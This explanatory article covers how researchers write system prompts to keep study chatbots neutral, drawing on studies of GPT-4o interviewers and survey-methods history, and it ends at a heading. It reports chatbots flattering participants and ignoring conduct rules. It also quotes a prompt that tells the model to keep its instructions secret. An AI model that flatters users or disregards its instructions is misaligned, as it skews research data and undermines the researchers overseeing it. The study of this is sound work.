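# Using System Prompts to Make a Language Model Neutral in Research Studies: What Instructions Can and Cannot Enforce

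## Neutral chatbots in research studies

A neutral research chatbot is a language model that researchers set up to talk with study participants while keeping its own views and approval out of the conversation. Social scientists use such chatbots to interview people about politics or work. Other researchers use them to guide people through personal reflection, or as the unbiased arm of an experiment. Researchers usually control the chatbot with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that they give the model before the conversation and that participants do not see. Much of the field evidence on how well this works comes from one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and newer models may behave differently.

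### How a system prompt reaches the model

A chatbot seems to remember its initial instructions because the study software resends them each time the model writes a message. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) describe this process in *Conversations at Scale* for their open-source interviewing platform, which ran on GPT-4o. The software sends the model the system prompt and the entire chat history, and the model writes the next message. After the participant answers, the software adds both messages to the history and sends everything to the model again. At the twentieth turn (a turn is one message by either party), the model receives the instructions and the nineteen earlier messages, and writes the twentieth from that text.

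Commercial services work in much the same way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its developer interface as stateless by default, meaning that the software must send the full conversation with each request. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic store the conversation so that the software sends only new messages. Either way, the model receives the instructions as text alongside a growing conversation, much of which the participant wrote.

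A participant's messages may conflict with the researcher's system prompt. Developers train their models to handle such conflicts by ranking the sources of instructions, and this ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the rule that a model should follow a lower-priority instruction, such as a user's request, only when it does not conflict with a higher-priority one. OpenAI ranks its own platform rules first, the developer's instructions second and the user's last. In a study, the researcher's system prompt counts as developer instructions and the participant's messages count as user instructions.

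The ranking is a trained tendency, not a guarantee. Developers instil it by fine-tuning (further training) the model on simulated conflicts, and the model has to generalise to conflicts it has not met, so gaps in the examples matter. Chen and colleagues found that the training sets of OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals, and that two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it, kept to the hierarchy significantly better after training on such cases. A participant who asks an interviewing chatbot to help with a cover letter instead would probably create a conflict of that sort. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that when the system prompt and the user asked for different output formats, the model followed the user by default. The paper also reports that the internal activity of three models could be used to identify which side had won, with an accuracy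 of 0.93 to 0.97, as one would expect if the outcome depends on a learned balance inside the model.

Even a chatbot that ranks its instructions perfectly could fail to stay neutral in a study. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates the question of whether a model satisfies an instruction from the question of which instruction prevails when two conflict. A participant who asks "What would you do?" creates a conflict with an instruction to voice no opinion. But a chatbot that calls an answer wonderful without being asked breaks its instructions when there is no conflict, and the instruction hierarchy doesn't address that kind of failure.

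### The jobs a neutral chatbot does

Interviewing is the most developed use. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had a model interview people in Germany about migration policy, in a study of 571 respondents. GPT-4o ran the typed interviews and OpenAI's GPT Realtime ran the spoken ones. They wanted conversation because a fixed questionnaire records only what its designers thought of in advance. They imagine three people who tick the same anti-immigration box for different reasons: one cannot find a flat in her city, another draws his own distinction between "sustainable" and "excessive" immigration, and a third has adopted a family norm without thinking it through. Geiecke and Jaravel used their platform to interview 466 Americans about what gives life meaning, and to conduct 422 interviews with French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election.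 Some of the French respondents preferred the chatbot to a human interviewer because they thought it would not judge them.

A chatbot that guides reflection has a more delicate task, because the conversation is meant to help the participant. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts from a randomised trial in which young adults reflected on their careers over four days, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering nearly identical questions in a static form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, the chatbot group ended slightly less committed to their career plans and more doubtful than the form group. The effects are small in standardised terms, but they are the opposite of what people hope for from such tools.

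*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 83 participants that compared three chatbots built on GPT-3.5. One always disagreed with the participant, one always agreed, and a balanced one offered an argument for the participant's view and an argument against it in each round. Nine of the 29 people who talked to the balanced chatbot changed their stated position afterwards. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how many would have changed their minds anyway, but assuming that a balanced chatbot leaves opinions unchanged would be rash.

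A chatbot's neutrality matters most when it is the control arm of an experiment, because the measured effect is then the difference between two chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic GPT-4o, which agreed with and supported the participant's views, with a neutral GPT-4o, which presented several perspectives without explicitly agreeing or disagreeing. If the neutral version had also flattered people, the comparison would probably have understated the effect of flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) depends even more on wording, since its two chatbot conditions differed only in the system prompt. Researchers sometimes avoid this difficulty by making the topic neutral. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the control group talked with an AI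 about something non-political, which controls for the experience of chatting and depends much less on how neutrally the chatbot behaves.

### Five meanings of "neutral"

Researchers want neutrality in all of these jobs, but they use the word in at least five ways.

- Giving both sides equal treatment. Song and colleagues built their balanced chatbot on this idea, with an argument for and an argument against in every round.
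- Voicing no opinion. Wuttke and colleagues instructed their interviewer to remain neutral and take no position on migration.
- Asking no leading questions. A leading question brings in new content, presupposes a view or passes judgement on the participant's answer. Geiecke and Jaravel's prompt is strict here and forbids the model to suggest possible answers, "not even a broad theme".
- Not judging or praising answers. Praise covers any approval or reassurance, from a "Great" at the start of a message to the endorsement of a plan.
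- Treating every participant alike. This one is a property of the whole study, and a single conversation cannot reveal it.

A chatbot's reply can be neutral in one respect but not in another. Suppose a participant in a study of housing policy writes that she opposes rent control because her uncle had to sell a flat he could no longer afford to maintain. The chatbot might reply, "Thank you, that is a really thoughtful answer. What happened with the flat?" This reply takes no position on rent control and asks an open question, but it praises her answer. Or the chatbot might reply, "Some people say rent control discourages repairs, others that it keeps tenants in their homes. Which weighs more with you?" This reply treats both sides equally and contains no praise, but the question is leading because she had not mentioned tenants, and the researcher can no longer know whether she would have done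 so unprompted.

A plain question such as "Could you tell me more about what happened with the flat?" avoids both objections, but we still don't know whether the chatbot treats people alike. If it asks opponents of rent control for their stories and supporters for their evidence, the two groups get different interviews, even though each reply may look harmless on its own.

Some of these meanings of neutrality conflict. A discussion partner that gives both sides equal treatment has to bring in arguments the participant never raised, which an interviewer must not do. Researchers also have to decide what treating participants "alike" means, because the same system prompt can apply the same rules to two people, but they will not read the same words. The replies depend on what each person wrote and on chance, which researchers adjust through a setting called temperature. Song and colleagues set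 it low, at 0.2, to keep replies stable, whereas Wuttke and colleagues ran their typed interviews at 0.8.

### Fixed wording or responsive questions

Survey researchers were debating interviewer neutrality long before language models existed. Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione took a strict position in their 1990 book on standardised interviewing, which has four rules that Houtkoop-Steenstra sets out in *Interaction and the Standardized Survey Interview*. Interviewers read each question exactly as worded, follow up on incomplete answers with probes that don't steer the respondent, record answers without using their own discretion, and give no positive or negative feedback on what the respondent said. Fowler and Mangione count any yes-or-no probe as directive. The reasoning is that if everyone hears the same words, differences between the answers must come from the respondents. Small changes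 in wording can have a large effect on answers. One 1941 study found a 21 percent difference in answers about freedom of speech depending on whether the question used "allowing" or "not forbidding".

Lucy Suchman and Brigitte Jordan objected that questions with the same wording don't always have the same meaning. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, illustrate this with a woman who is asked whether she had more than one job last week. She baby-sits for several families and wants to know whether that counts as one job. A strict interviewer keeps to the standard wording and leaves her to decide, while a conversational interviewer, in Conrad and Schober's sense, standardises the meaning by explaining that the survey counts her baby-sitting as one job.

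*How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* reports an earlier laboratory test of this by the same two researchers. Census Bureau interviewers telephoned people who answered from fictional scenarios, so the correct answers were known. One question was how many half bathrooms a house had. Some respondents had a floor plan showing a small room with a toilet and a sink, which plainly counts. Others had one showing a room with a single fixture, which does not count under the official definition, though few people would know that.

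| | Strict interviews | Conversational interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, clear cases | 97% | 98% |
| Correct answers, complicated cases | 28% | 87% |
| Median length | 3.41 minutes | 11.47 minutes |

Supporters of strict interviewing worried that helpful interviewers would mislead people, a risk that was real but small. When conversational interviewers gave explicit information, some of it was wrong about 7 percent of the time.

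The result held up outside the laboratory. In the 2000 study, 227 people across the United States answered the same ten questions twice, about a week apart, and everyone's first interview was strict. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020) report in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* that answers changed 22 percent of the time when the second interview was conversational and 11 percent when it was strict again. The changes seem to have been corrections, since 95 percent of the "yes" answers about purchases in the conversational second interviews were based on things that officially counted, compared with 57 percent in the strict ones. In their own telephone survey of 490 people, Hubbard and colleagues found that the benefit extends to questions of opinion. Strict wording was mainly supposed to keep answers from varying between interviewers, but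 they also cite evidence that the conversational method does not generally increase this variation.

Less of this carries over to chatbots than the shared word "conversational" suggests. Conrad and Schober's interviewers used official definitions to explain fixed questions. A chatbot that asks somebody why she distrusts a policy has no official definition to use, and it asks follow-up questions to draw out her reasons. The experiments support letting an interviewer explain what a question means, but they did not test free follow-ups. The case for those rests on the other argument, that a fixed questionnaire misses whatever its designers did not foresee.

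Most designers of interviewing chatbots use semi-structured interviews, which combine fixed questions with improvised follow-ups. Wuttke and colleagues gave their model a guide with core questions and left it free to follow up. Geiecke and Jaravel fixed the opening question so that every interview starts the same way. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers have the main questions asked verbatim to keep interviews comparable, while a model writes follow-up questions in response to each answer. Researchers can inspect the fixed questions before the study begins. Most of the risk to neutrality lies in the follow-ups, which they cannot inspect in advance because the model writes them during the interview.

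### Fidelity

A chatbot's fidelity is the degree to which it followed its instructions during the study. Nepal and colleagues take the idea from health research, where checking that patients received the intended treatment is basic practice. By that standard, a system prompt that nobody has compared with the transcripts is an unverified treatment. The check affects how a result can be interpreted. If people have more doubts after using a reflection chatbot that was instructed to be neutral, neutrality may be bad for reflection, or the chatbot may not have been neutral, and outcome surveys alone cannot show which.

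Human interviewers have the same problem. Houtkoop-Steenstra cites an analysis of tape-recorded interviews in which more than 30 percent of the questions were not asked as required. Fowler and Mangione suggest that this is partly because interviewers like to be considerate and feel that the rules get in the way. Human and AI interviewers should therefore be held to the same standard. Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2025) did this by randomly assigning students to a human or an AI interviewer with identical questionnaires and assessing how well each kept to the guidelines.

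Fidelity also has several aspects. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), a study of voice assistants in the care of older adults, measures how much of the planned session structure the assistant covered, how many of the evidence-based components it delivered, and what share of its turns strayed. An assistant could do well on the first two and still stray often. Ibrahim and colleagues benchmarked their chatbots before the study, had a language model evaluate a sample of the real conversations, and asked participants how validating or challenging the chatbot had been. They had reason to check, since they considered language models biased towards sycophancy and had added a second model call to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

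## Writing the system prompt

Once researchers have decided which kind of neutrality a study needs, they have to turn it into instructions for the model. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites evidence that different system prompts can dramatically change how an interviewer behaves and what it asks. The prompt that Geiecke and Jaravel published with their interviewing platform is a good one to examine because other researchers can reuse it, and sociologists and respondents rated the interviews it produced.

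### An interviewer's prompt, part by part

The prompt opens by assigning the model the role of a professor at a leading research university who specialises in qualitative interviewing. The model must not share its instructions with the respondent. Geiecke and Jaravel included the role to direct the model towards relevant knowledge. The role alone does little to make the model neutral, since professors also have opinions.

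The interview outline comes next, and researchers rewrite it for each topic. It sets a goal, allows up to around 30 questions, and specifies the exact first message. In the interviews about housing, for example, the model greets the respondent, asks what led them to live in their current home, and invites them to ask questions if anything is unclear. The fixed opening helps researchers treat participants alike. Near the end, the model asks whether the respondent wants to discuss anything else, then asks them to rate from 1 to 4 how well the interview captures their views.

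The general instructions are the same for every topic. They are six principles that Geiecke and Jaravel drew from *Qualitative Literacy*, a 2022 guide by the sociologists Mario Small and Jessica Calarco.

| Principle | What the model has to do | Kind of neutrality it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Non-directive questions | Let the respondent raise the topics, ask open follow-up questions, never suggest an answer | No leading questions |
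| Palpable evidence | Ask about particular events, people and places | None directly |
| Cognitive empathy | Find out how the respondent sees the world and where their views come from | None directly |
| Openness to all views | Assume no view, provoke no defensiveness, convey that different views are welcome | No leading questions, no judgement |
| One question per message | Ask a single question each time | None directly, though it makes answers easier to interpret |
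| Staying on topic | Decline unrelated conversation and return to the interview | Treating participants alike, to a small extent |

The prompt has no rule against praising answers or voicing opinions. The instruction to convey that different views are welcome might even encourage reassurance, such as "That's a perfectly valid view." The instruction on cognitive empathy carries the opposite risk. It tells the model to evaluate the "coherence, thoughtfulness, and consistency" of the respondent's views. A sociologist would do this silently, but a chatbot may point out a contradiction, which the respondent could reasonably take as a challenge. The prompt also has no instruction to treat both sides equally, which is right for an interviewer's prompt.

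Researchers can change any of this. *Our Open-Source Tool Allows AI-Assisted Qualitative Research at Scale*, published by Social Science Space, suggests that a researcher from another school might ask for narratives instead of concrete examples. Someone studying a disputed topic could also add the missing rules on praise and opinions.

### Exit codes

The last part of the prompt deals with ending the conversation. The model can only produce text, so it can't close the chat window. Geiecke and Jaravel gave it two meaningless codes to send. The model sends "5j3k" if the respondent writes something legally or ethically problematic, and "x7y8" when it has finished the outline or the respondent doesn't want to continue. When the software finds a code in one of the model's messages, it shows a prewritten message instead and closes the chat. For the interviews about meaning in life, they added a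 code for answers that might indicate depression, which brings up a message with links to government mental health resources.

Exit codes help with neutrality because the researcher writes the last words participants read, where a model might otherwise compliment their answers. But the model still decides when to send a code. If it treated a harsh remark about immigrants as problematic and an equally harsh remark about nationalists as acceptable, it would cut short one side's interviews. A study on a disputed topic therefore needs a narrow definition of "problematic". It also needs separate codes for finishing and for stopping early, because the code "x7y8" covers both and a researcher cannot tell from the code alone which happened.

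### Ratings from sociologists and respondents

Sociology PhD students from Harvard and the London School of Economics graded twenty of the chatbot's interviews, with two students grading each transcript. They compared its performance with what a human expert could have achieved by text chat, on a scale where 3 meant an average expert and 5 the best. The average grade was 2.95, and no transcript received a 5. The two grades for the same transcript correlated only moderately, at 0.41.

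Geiecke and Jaravel ran a second comparison that included human interviewers. Graded against the same text-chat standard, the AI's spoken interviews averaged 3.9, face-to-face interviews by humans 3.6, the AI's typed interviews 3.2, and typed interviews by humans 2.8. Each average is based on 15 to 17 grades, so the gap between the two kinds of typed interview could easily be due to chance.

Respondents in the study of meaning in life mostly liked the chatbot. For a future interview, 43 percent preferred an AI, 19 percent preferred a human and the rest did not mind. They rated the interview 3.58 out of 4 for capturing their views, while people who typed answers into plain text boxes rated their own texts 3.45. The interviewed respondents also wrote 142 percent more words than the text-box group. One critic said the AI was too fast and that it felt like an interrogation.

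These numbers are evidence that the prompt produces decent interviews, but only weak evidence that the interviews are neutral. The graders judged overall quality, and respondents could have given high scores to a chatbot that flattered them. All the typed interviews also ran on a single snapshot (a frozen version) of GPT-4o from May 2024, and the spoken ones on a GPT-4o audio model from June 2025. Researchers who reuse the prompt today will probably run it on a different model, and they may not be able to keep the same model for a whole study. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), the interviewer was DeepSeek-R1 for the first group of participants and DeepSeek-V4 for the second, because the provider withdrew R1 in between.

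### A prompt for a balanced discussion partner

A chatbot that discusses a topic with people needs different instructions from one that interviews them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people each talk about self-driving cars with one of four GPT-4o chatbots. They wrote two versions of the instructions for the chatbot's stance (what it says about the topic) and two for its demeanour (how it says it), and gave each chatbot a different combination.

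For the balanced stance, the model was instructed to begin with an overview of benefits and concerns, keep including both pros and cons "regardless of the user's stance", and check after each response that it had covered both sides. For the alternative stance, it had to find out what the participant thought and then argue for it. The neutral demeanour required the model to avoid "expressions of emotion, praise, or subjective validation", whereas the complimentary one required warmth and came with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!"

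The phrase "regardless of the user's stance" is worth copying because it covers the situation where balance is most likely to fail. The self-check looks less useful. If the model detects that it has left out one side, it is supposed to adjust its next reply, but by then the participant has already read the unbalanced one.

Separating stance from demeanour mattered. Participants rated the chatbot that agreed with them as more authentic when its tone was neutral (4.09 out of 7) than when it was complimentary (3.55). A researcher who writes only "use a neutral tone" may therefore get a chatbot that agrees with the participant and sounds more credible because of its tone.

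The experiment also shows how easily a prompt can change two things at once. Sun and Wang instructed the neutral chatbot to use a professional style and "concise, structured language", and the complimentary one to use conversational language suited to a general audience. They acknowledge that this may mix up neutrality with formality, but argue that chatbots that avoid praise usually sound more formal anyway and that commercial products tend to combine the two. That is a fair reason if the aim is to study such products. But participants felt less of a human presence with the neutral chatbot, and the experiment cannot show whether the lack of compliments or the stiff language caused this. Using the same style instruction in both prompts would have largely avoided the problem.

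Participants also barely noticed the difference in demeanour, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81 on a seven-point scale covering qualities such as warmth, friendliness and politeness. The neutral chatbots may have kept praising people despite the instruction, or they may have scored well just by being polite.

### Prohibitions and positive instructions

Both prompts rely partly on telling the model what not to do. Such instructions are common, and *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found at least one in roughly 31 percent of the prompts it collected from software code. It is harder than it seems to determine whether they work less well than positive instructions.

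In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of an exact length and varied only the wording of that requirement. The results below are for eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Wording of the rule | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
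| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |

The negative wordings in the last two rows did about as well as the positive wording, so negation alone doesn't explain the poor results in the first three. A further test on nine of the models suggests that length and word order also matter. The short positive rule succeeded 54.9 percent of the time, a longer positive sentence 48.2 percent, and a positive sentence with the number at the end 36.7 percent, close to the worst "avoid" wording at 33.8 percent. When the task was to produce valid JSON (a structured data format), the "avoid" wording did best. Overall, these results favour short rules that put the required behaviour near the start. However, Zhan and colleagues tested single answers without a system prompt,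 so applying this to a long interview takes some extrapolation.

Another problem with prohibitions is that they often name the thing they forbid. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, told a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, not to use a particular word in a one-word answer. The model broke the rule in 5 percent of samples when it would have been unlikely to choose that word anyway, and in 44 percent when the word was the obvious answer. Among the prompts where the rule failed, it had made the forbidden word more likely in 27 percent of cases. In most of them, the rule made the word less likely, but not by enough to prevent it. If larger models behave similarly in conversation, a ban on "Great!" will be least reliable where the model would otherwise be almost certain to write it.

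Some evidence also favours prohibitions. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave three models formatting rules together with another task, and found that compliance fell by 2 to 21 percent. It fell most for rules about the end of the reply. It hardly fell for prohibitions, as Kutomanov (2026) points out when reviewing such tests in *Instruction Capacity*. The larger drop for rules about the end of the reply may matter for interviewers, because the question usually comes at the end of the message.

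Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, gave GPT-4o and human analysts a list of common interviewing mistakes to avoid. Raters found the model's follow-up questions clearer, more relevant and more informative than the human ones. Without this guidance, the model's questions had been no worse than the human ones. So GPT-4o can use a list of mistakes, though the study didn't test whether positive advice would have worked as well.

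On this evidence, removing every "do not" from a prompt would be a mistake. "Never suggest an answer" is short and clear. "Avoid praise" is weaker because it doesn't tell the model what to write instead, which a positive instruction can do. The next section covers how often models obey rules about conduct and whether it helps to turn them into rules that someone can count.

### Example questions

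Geiecke and Jaravel gave their model four sample follow-up questions, including "Why is this important to you?" and "Can you offer an example?", and told it that the best question depends on the context. Examples like these don't compromise neutrality because they introduce no content of their own.

A chatbot interviewer may ask everyone the same generic questions. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) had a customised ChatGPT interview 66 people, with instructions to ask one question at a time and request concrete examples. They did not control which underlying model participants used. Participants most often complained that the questions were generic and that the chatbot was not very sensitive to their answers (28.8 percent each). The study had no comparison prompt, so the instructions may not have caused these problems.

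One remedy is to have the model quote the participant in its follow-up questions, as the interviewer in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* did. "Could you tell me more about the flat your uncle had to sell?" is specific to one person but introduces no new content. Another is to write suggested follow-ups for each main question, as *Can AI interview?* (2026) did. That takes more work, and each suggestion needs checking for leading content. None of these studies compared the same prompt with and without examples, so the case for including examples rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

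### Long and short prompts

Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, tested a very short prompt and a long one with GPT-4o in interviews about what a client wants from new software. The short prompt initially gave the model only a role, and the model waited for requests like an assistant. When they added an instruction to ask questions, the model sometimes overwhelmed people with several at once. The final version had three sentences, the last of which limited the model to one question at a time, or two if they concerned one specific topic. With the long prompt, which contained a five-step interview guide, the model also asked stacked questions (two or more in one turn) during testing, until they added a similar limit.

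Across 33 simulated interviews, the chatbot made about as many mistakes as human interviewers do. The one-question rule was evidently still necessary even with the detailed guide. The exception for related questions was probably unwise for research, since almost any two questions in an interview are related. A published excerpt shows the short-prompt chatbot asking two numbered questions in each message.

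A prompt's length seems to matter less than its content. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) doubled the length of a prompt for a small model, Qwen3-4B, by pasting in a second copy. The model's score on a test of using software tools barely changed, from 22.9 to 23.6. Adding two relevant instructions instead raised the score to 36.0.

But each added instruction is one more that the model can break. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays under a growing list of rules that a program could check. With 10 rules, the share of essays that obeyed all of them ranged from 59 percent (Qwen 27B) to 94 percent (Claude Sonnet 5). With 40 rules it ranged from 9 to 31 percent, and with 80 it was practically zero. Much of this decline occurs because small failure rates compound. If a model keeps each rule 97 percent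 of the time, and its lapses are independent, it keeps all 10 rules in 74 percent of its replies (0.97¹⁰) and all 40 in only 30 percent.

The six principles in the Geiecke and Jaravel prompt contain more than a dozen separate demands, which puts the prompt at the lower end of this range. The comparison is rough because tests of this kind mostly use simple rules about words and format, whereas an interviewer's prompt consists largely of if/then rules and rules that depend on meaning. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), another study of many simultaneous instructions, lists the omission of both these kinds of rules among its limitations.

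Writers can worry less about layout. Eliav found no reliable advantage for headings and bullet points over plain text, and *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between a rule's place in the list and whether models followed it. It is more useful to delete any instruction that doesn't serve the study's chosen meaning of neutral or another definite purpose.

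### Opinions, digressions and stopping

Participants will sometimes ask the chatbot what it thinks. The Geiecke and Jaravel prompt has no rule for this, although it is one of the moments when neutrality matters most. The prompt's instruction to avoid unrelated conversation doesn't cover such questions, because a question about the chatbot's view of rent control is related to an interview about rent control.

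How a chatbot should respond when a participant asks for its opinion depends on its job. A balanced discussion partner can give arguments on both sides, as Sun and Wang instructed theirs to do. An interviewer that did this would be suggesting ideas to the participant, so it should decline briefly and return to its question. The simplest way to keep the reply consistent is to write it out in the prompt. The reply should explain that the interviewer is keeping its views out of the conversation, rather than claim that it has none, because the model may behave as if it does.

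Requests for clarification need a different rule. A participant who asks whether "rent control" includes limits on yearly increases is trying to answer accurately, and the experiments with human interviewers described earlier suggest that explaining the term would help. The researcher has to put the definition in the prompt, because otherwise the model will supply its own, which may vary between participants.

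Both prompts tell the model to stick to its subject, but only the interviewer's prompt tells it to steer the participant back after a digression. Neither prompt supplies wording for handling digressions. A fixed sentence would keep the chatbot from sounding friendlier to some people than to others.

Letting participants stop early is a matter of sampling as well as courtesy. Sun and Wang had their chatbot give participants a four-digit code at the end of the discussion, which they needed to continue the survey. Of the 250 people recruited, 19 did not provide the code and were left out of the analysis. If a chatbot's manner drives some people away, a study that excludes them will make that manner look more agreeable than it was. Giving people who stop early a code that lets them take the same survey as everyone else would keep more of them in the data.

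### A sample prompt

The following prompt applies these choices to an interview about rent control. It contains about a dozen instructions, and researchers would still have to test it on their own model.

> You are interviewing a member of the public about rent control, which here means any law that limits how much landlords can charge or how fast they can raise rents. Find out what this person thinks and why.

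The definition gives the chatbot a standard answer if someone asks what the term covers. Researchers should check that both supporters and opponents accept the definition as fair.

> Start with exactly this message: "Hello. I'd like to ask you about rent control. What do you think about it?"

The question is open and mentions neither landlords nor tenants.

> After that, write exactly one question in each message and nothing else, unless one of the replies below applies.

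This rule is phrased positively and puts the number near the start. It excludes praise and opinions, so the prompt doesn't have to mention them. But it makes the interviewer curt, and some participants may feel interrogated. A fixed acknowledgement before each question, such as "I see", would soften the tone without favouring anyone.

> Ask about the participant's view, then their reasons, then their experiences. Build each question on their words, for example "Could you tell me more about [their words]?" or "How did you come to that view?" Bring up only arguments, people and consequences they have already mentioned.

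The fixed order lets both supporters and opponents give reasons and tell stories. The last sentence is a positive version of the rule against suggesting answers.

> If the participant asks for your opinion, reply: "I'm keeping my views out of this so that the interview is about yours." If they ask what rent control means, give the definition above. If they change the subject, reply: "Let's go back to rent control." After any of these replies, repeat your last question.

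The scripted replies cover the situations in which the model would otherwise have to improvise.

> At the end, ask whether the participant would like to add anything. When they have nothing to add, reply only with k4t9. If they want to stop early, reply only with m2w6. If they say they may harm themselves or someone else, reply only with r8c3.

The software needs a prewritten message for each code. The third code covers a specific danger instead of "problematic" content in general, so a participant can be as rude as they like about landlords or tenants without ending the interview.

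## Which conduct instructions models follow

Researchers who write a careful prompt still have to check how much of it the chatbot follows. The fullest check so far is by Nepal and colleagues, who compared transcripts from the career-reflection trial introduced earlier with the chatbot's instructions. The transcripts cover 687 sessions with 185 participants and contain 17,930 turns, 9,317 of them written by the chatbot.

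### One model under two prompts

The trial ran twice on GPT-4o. The first run, in May and June 2025, recruited university and community college students. The second, in October and November, used a larger online sample matched to the United States census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, turned the strategy into three concrete steps, and pictured their future selves.

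The trial team rewrote the system prompt between the two runs because the students had found the chatbot repetitive. The first prompt cast the model as a "career reflection facilitator" and controlled it tightly. The second cast it as a "conversation partner" and gave it more freedom, but set a stricter limit on length and warned more firmly against praise. To see how well the chatbot followed these rules, Nepal and colleagues used language models to label every turn, after checking the models' labels against those of human coders.

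| Subject of the rule | First prompt | What happened | Second prompt | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | Avoid long responses | 24% of replies within two sentences | One or two sentences | 72% within two sentences |
| Number of questions | One at a time | 39% of turns stacked questions | No such rule | 42% stacked questions |
| Praise | Only when necessary or appropriate | 84% of turns | Do not automatically validate everything | 52% of turns |
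| Challenge | No rule | 1.1% of turns | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% of turns |
| Advice | Offer suggestions | 20% of turns | Not mentioned | 8% of turns |
| Summaries | Connect and synthesise insights | 89% of turns restated answers | Summarise occasionally | 84% restated answers |
| Session length | At least 15 responses from the participant | 7% of sessions reached 15 | No minimum | Not applicable |
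| Ending | Scripted | Ran in 97% of sessions | Scripted | Ran in 98% of sessions |

The chatbot followed instructions most reliably when the researchers had scripted its words. It delivered the scripted ending in almost every session, and it used the prompt's wording in the few turns that called for the crisis script or the script for stopping early.

The chatbot also kept fairly well to the two-sentence limit. Another 20 percent of replies ran to three sentences, so most breaches were small. But compliance fell from 82 percent of replies early in a session to 62 percent after the fifteenth turn. The chatbot had the most trouble with the third activity, in which it had to collect four details about each of three steps.

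The request for gentle challenges had no visible effect. In the second run, 55 percent of participants finished all their sessions without receiving one. Human coders agreed less often about challenges than about any other label, and the definition was narrow, covering only doubts or counterpoints that the chatbot raised and the participant hadn't mentioned. A question like "Why does that matter so much to you?" might feel challenging but would probably not count. Still, the rate of challenges didn't differ between the two prompts, as it should have if the instruction had much effect.

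This failure does not matter for an interviewer chatbot, which should not be raising doubts anyway. But a chatbot that guides reflection tends to favour whatever the participant thought of first if it never questions a plan.

### Countable rules and manner rules

Nepal and colleagues explain these results by dividing the instructions into two kinds. Anyone can check a countable rule, such as a limit of two sentences, by looking at the text. A manner rule, such as "do not be overly agreeable", describes how to behave, and checking whether a reply obeyed it takes judgement. They conclude that the chatbot followed only countable rules.

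They also expect the split to persist in models after GPT-4o, because developers train and test models on what they can score. IFEval, a widely used benchmark for instruction following, leaves out requests for a funny tone, for example, since a program can't reliably decide whether a reply is funny. A model could therefore score well on such benchmarks and still fail to follow half of a typical interviewer's prompt.

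The distinction is useful, but the results don't divide as neatly as the conclusion implies. The researchers acknowledge that some countable rules failed outright. The first prompt limited the chatbot to one question at a time and the second did not, yet the share of turns with stacked questions was almost the same. The researchers call the result for challenge the cleanest evidence in their study because the instruction appeared in only one prompt and made no difference. The one-question rule, which is countable, failed in the same way.

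The fifteen-response minimum worked even less well. Participants averaged 9.2 messages per session under that rule and 14.2 in the second run, which had no minimum. To obey the rule, the model would have had to keep count across the whole conversation, and the participant would have had to keep answering.

Some behaviour that takes judgement to score did change. Praise fell from 84 to 52 percent of turns under the firmer wording, and advice fell from 20 to 8 percent once the prompt stopped asking for it. Nepal and colleagues group advice with the countable rules, but deciding whether a sentence is advice or a question also takes judgement. Praise was no harder to score than stacked questions. The two human coders agreed equally well on both, with a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

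It is unclear whether the prompt's wording caused any of these changes, because the participants changed along with it. The second group was almost five years older on average and came from the general population. Several rules also changed at once. The length limit may have reduced praise as a side effect, because replies shrank from 59 words to 41, leaving less room for compliments.

Whether a model follows a rule probably depends on its habits as well as on whether the rule is countable, as in Rana's experiments with forbidden words. Praising people and asking several questions at once seem to be habits, whereas posting a completion code conflicts with no obvious habit. But habit can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o also tended to write long replies and a precise limit changed that considerably. On this evidence, the safest instructions either supply the exact words or set a number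 that applies to a single reply.

Vague wording is another problem. The second prompt told the chatbot not to "automatically validate everything the user says", and a chatbot that praises half the time technically follows that instruction. The researchers plainly wanted less praise than they got, but they didn't specify how much was acceptable.

### Stacked questions

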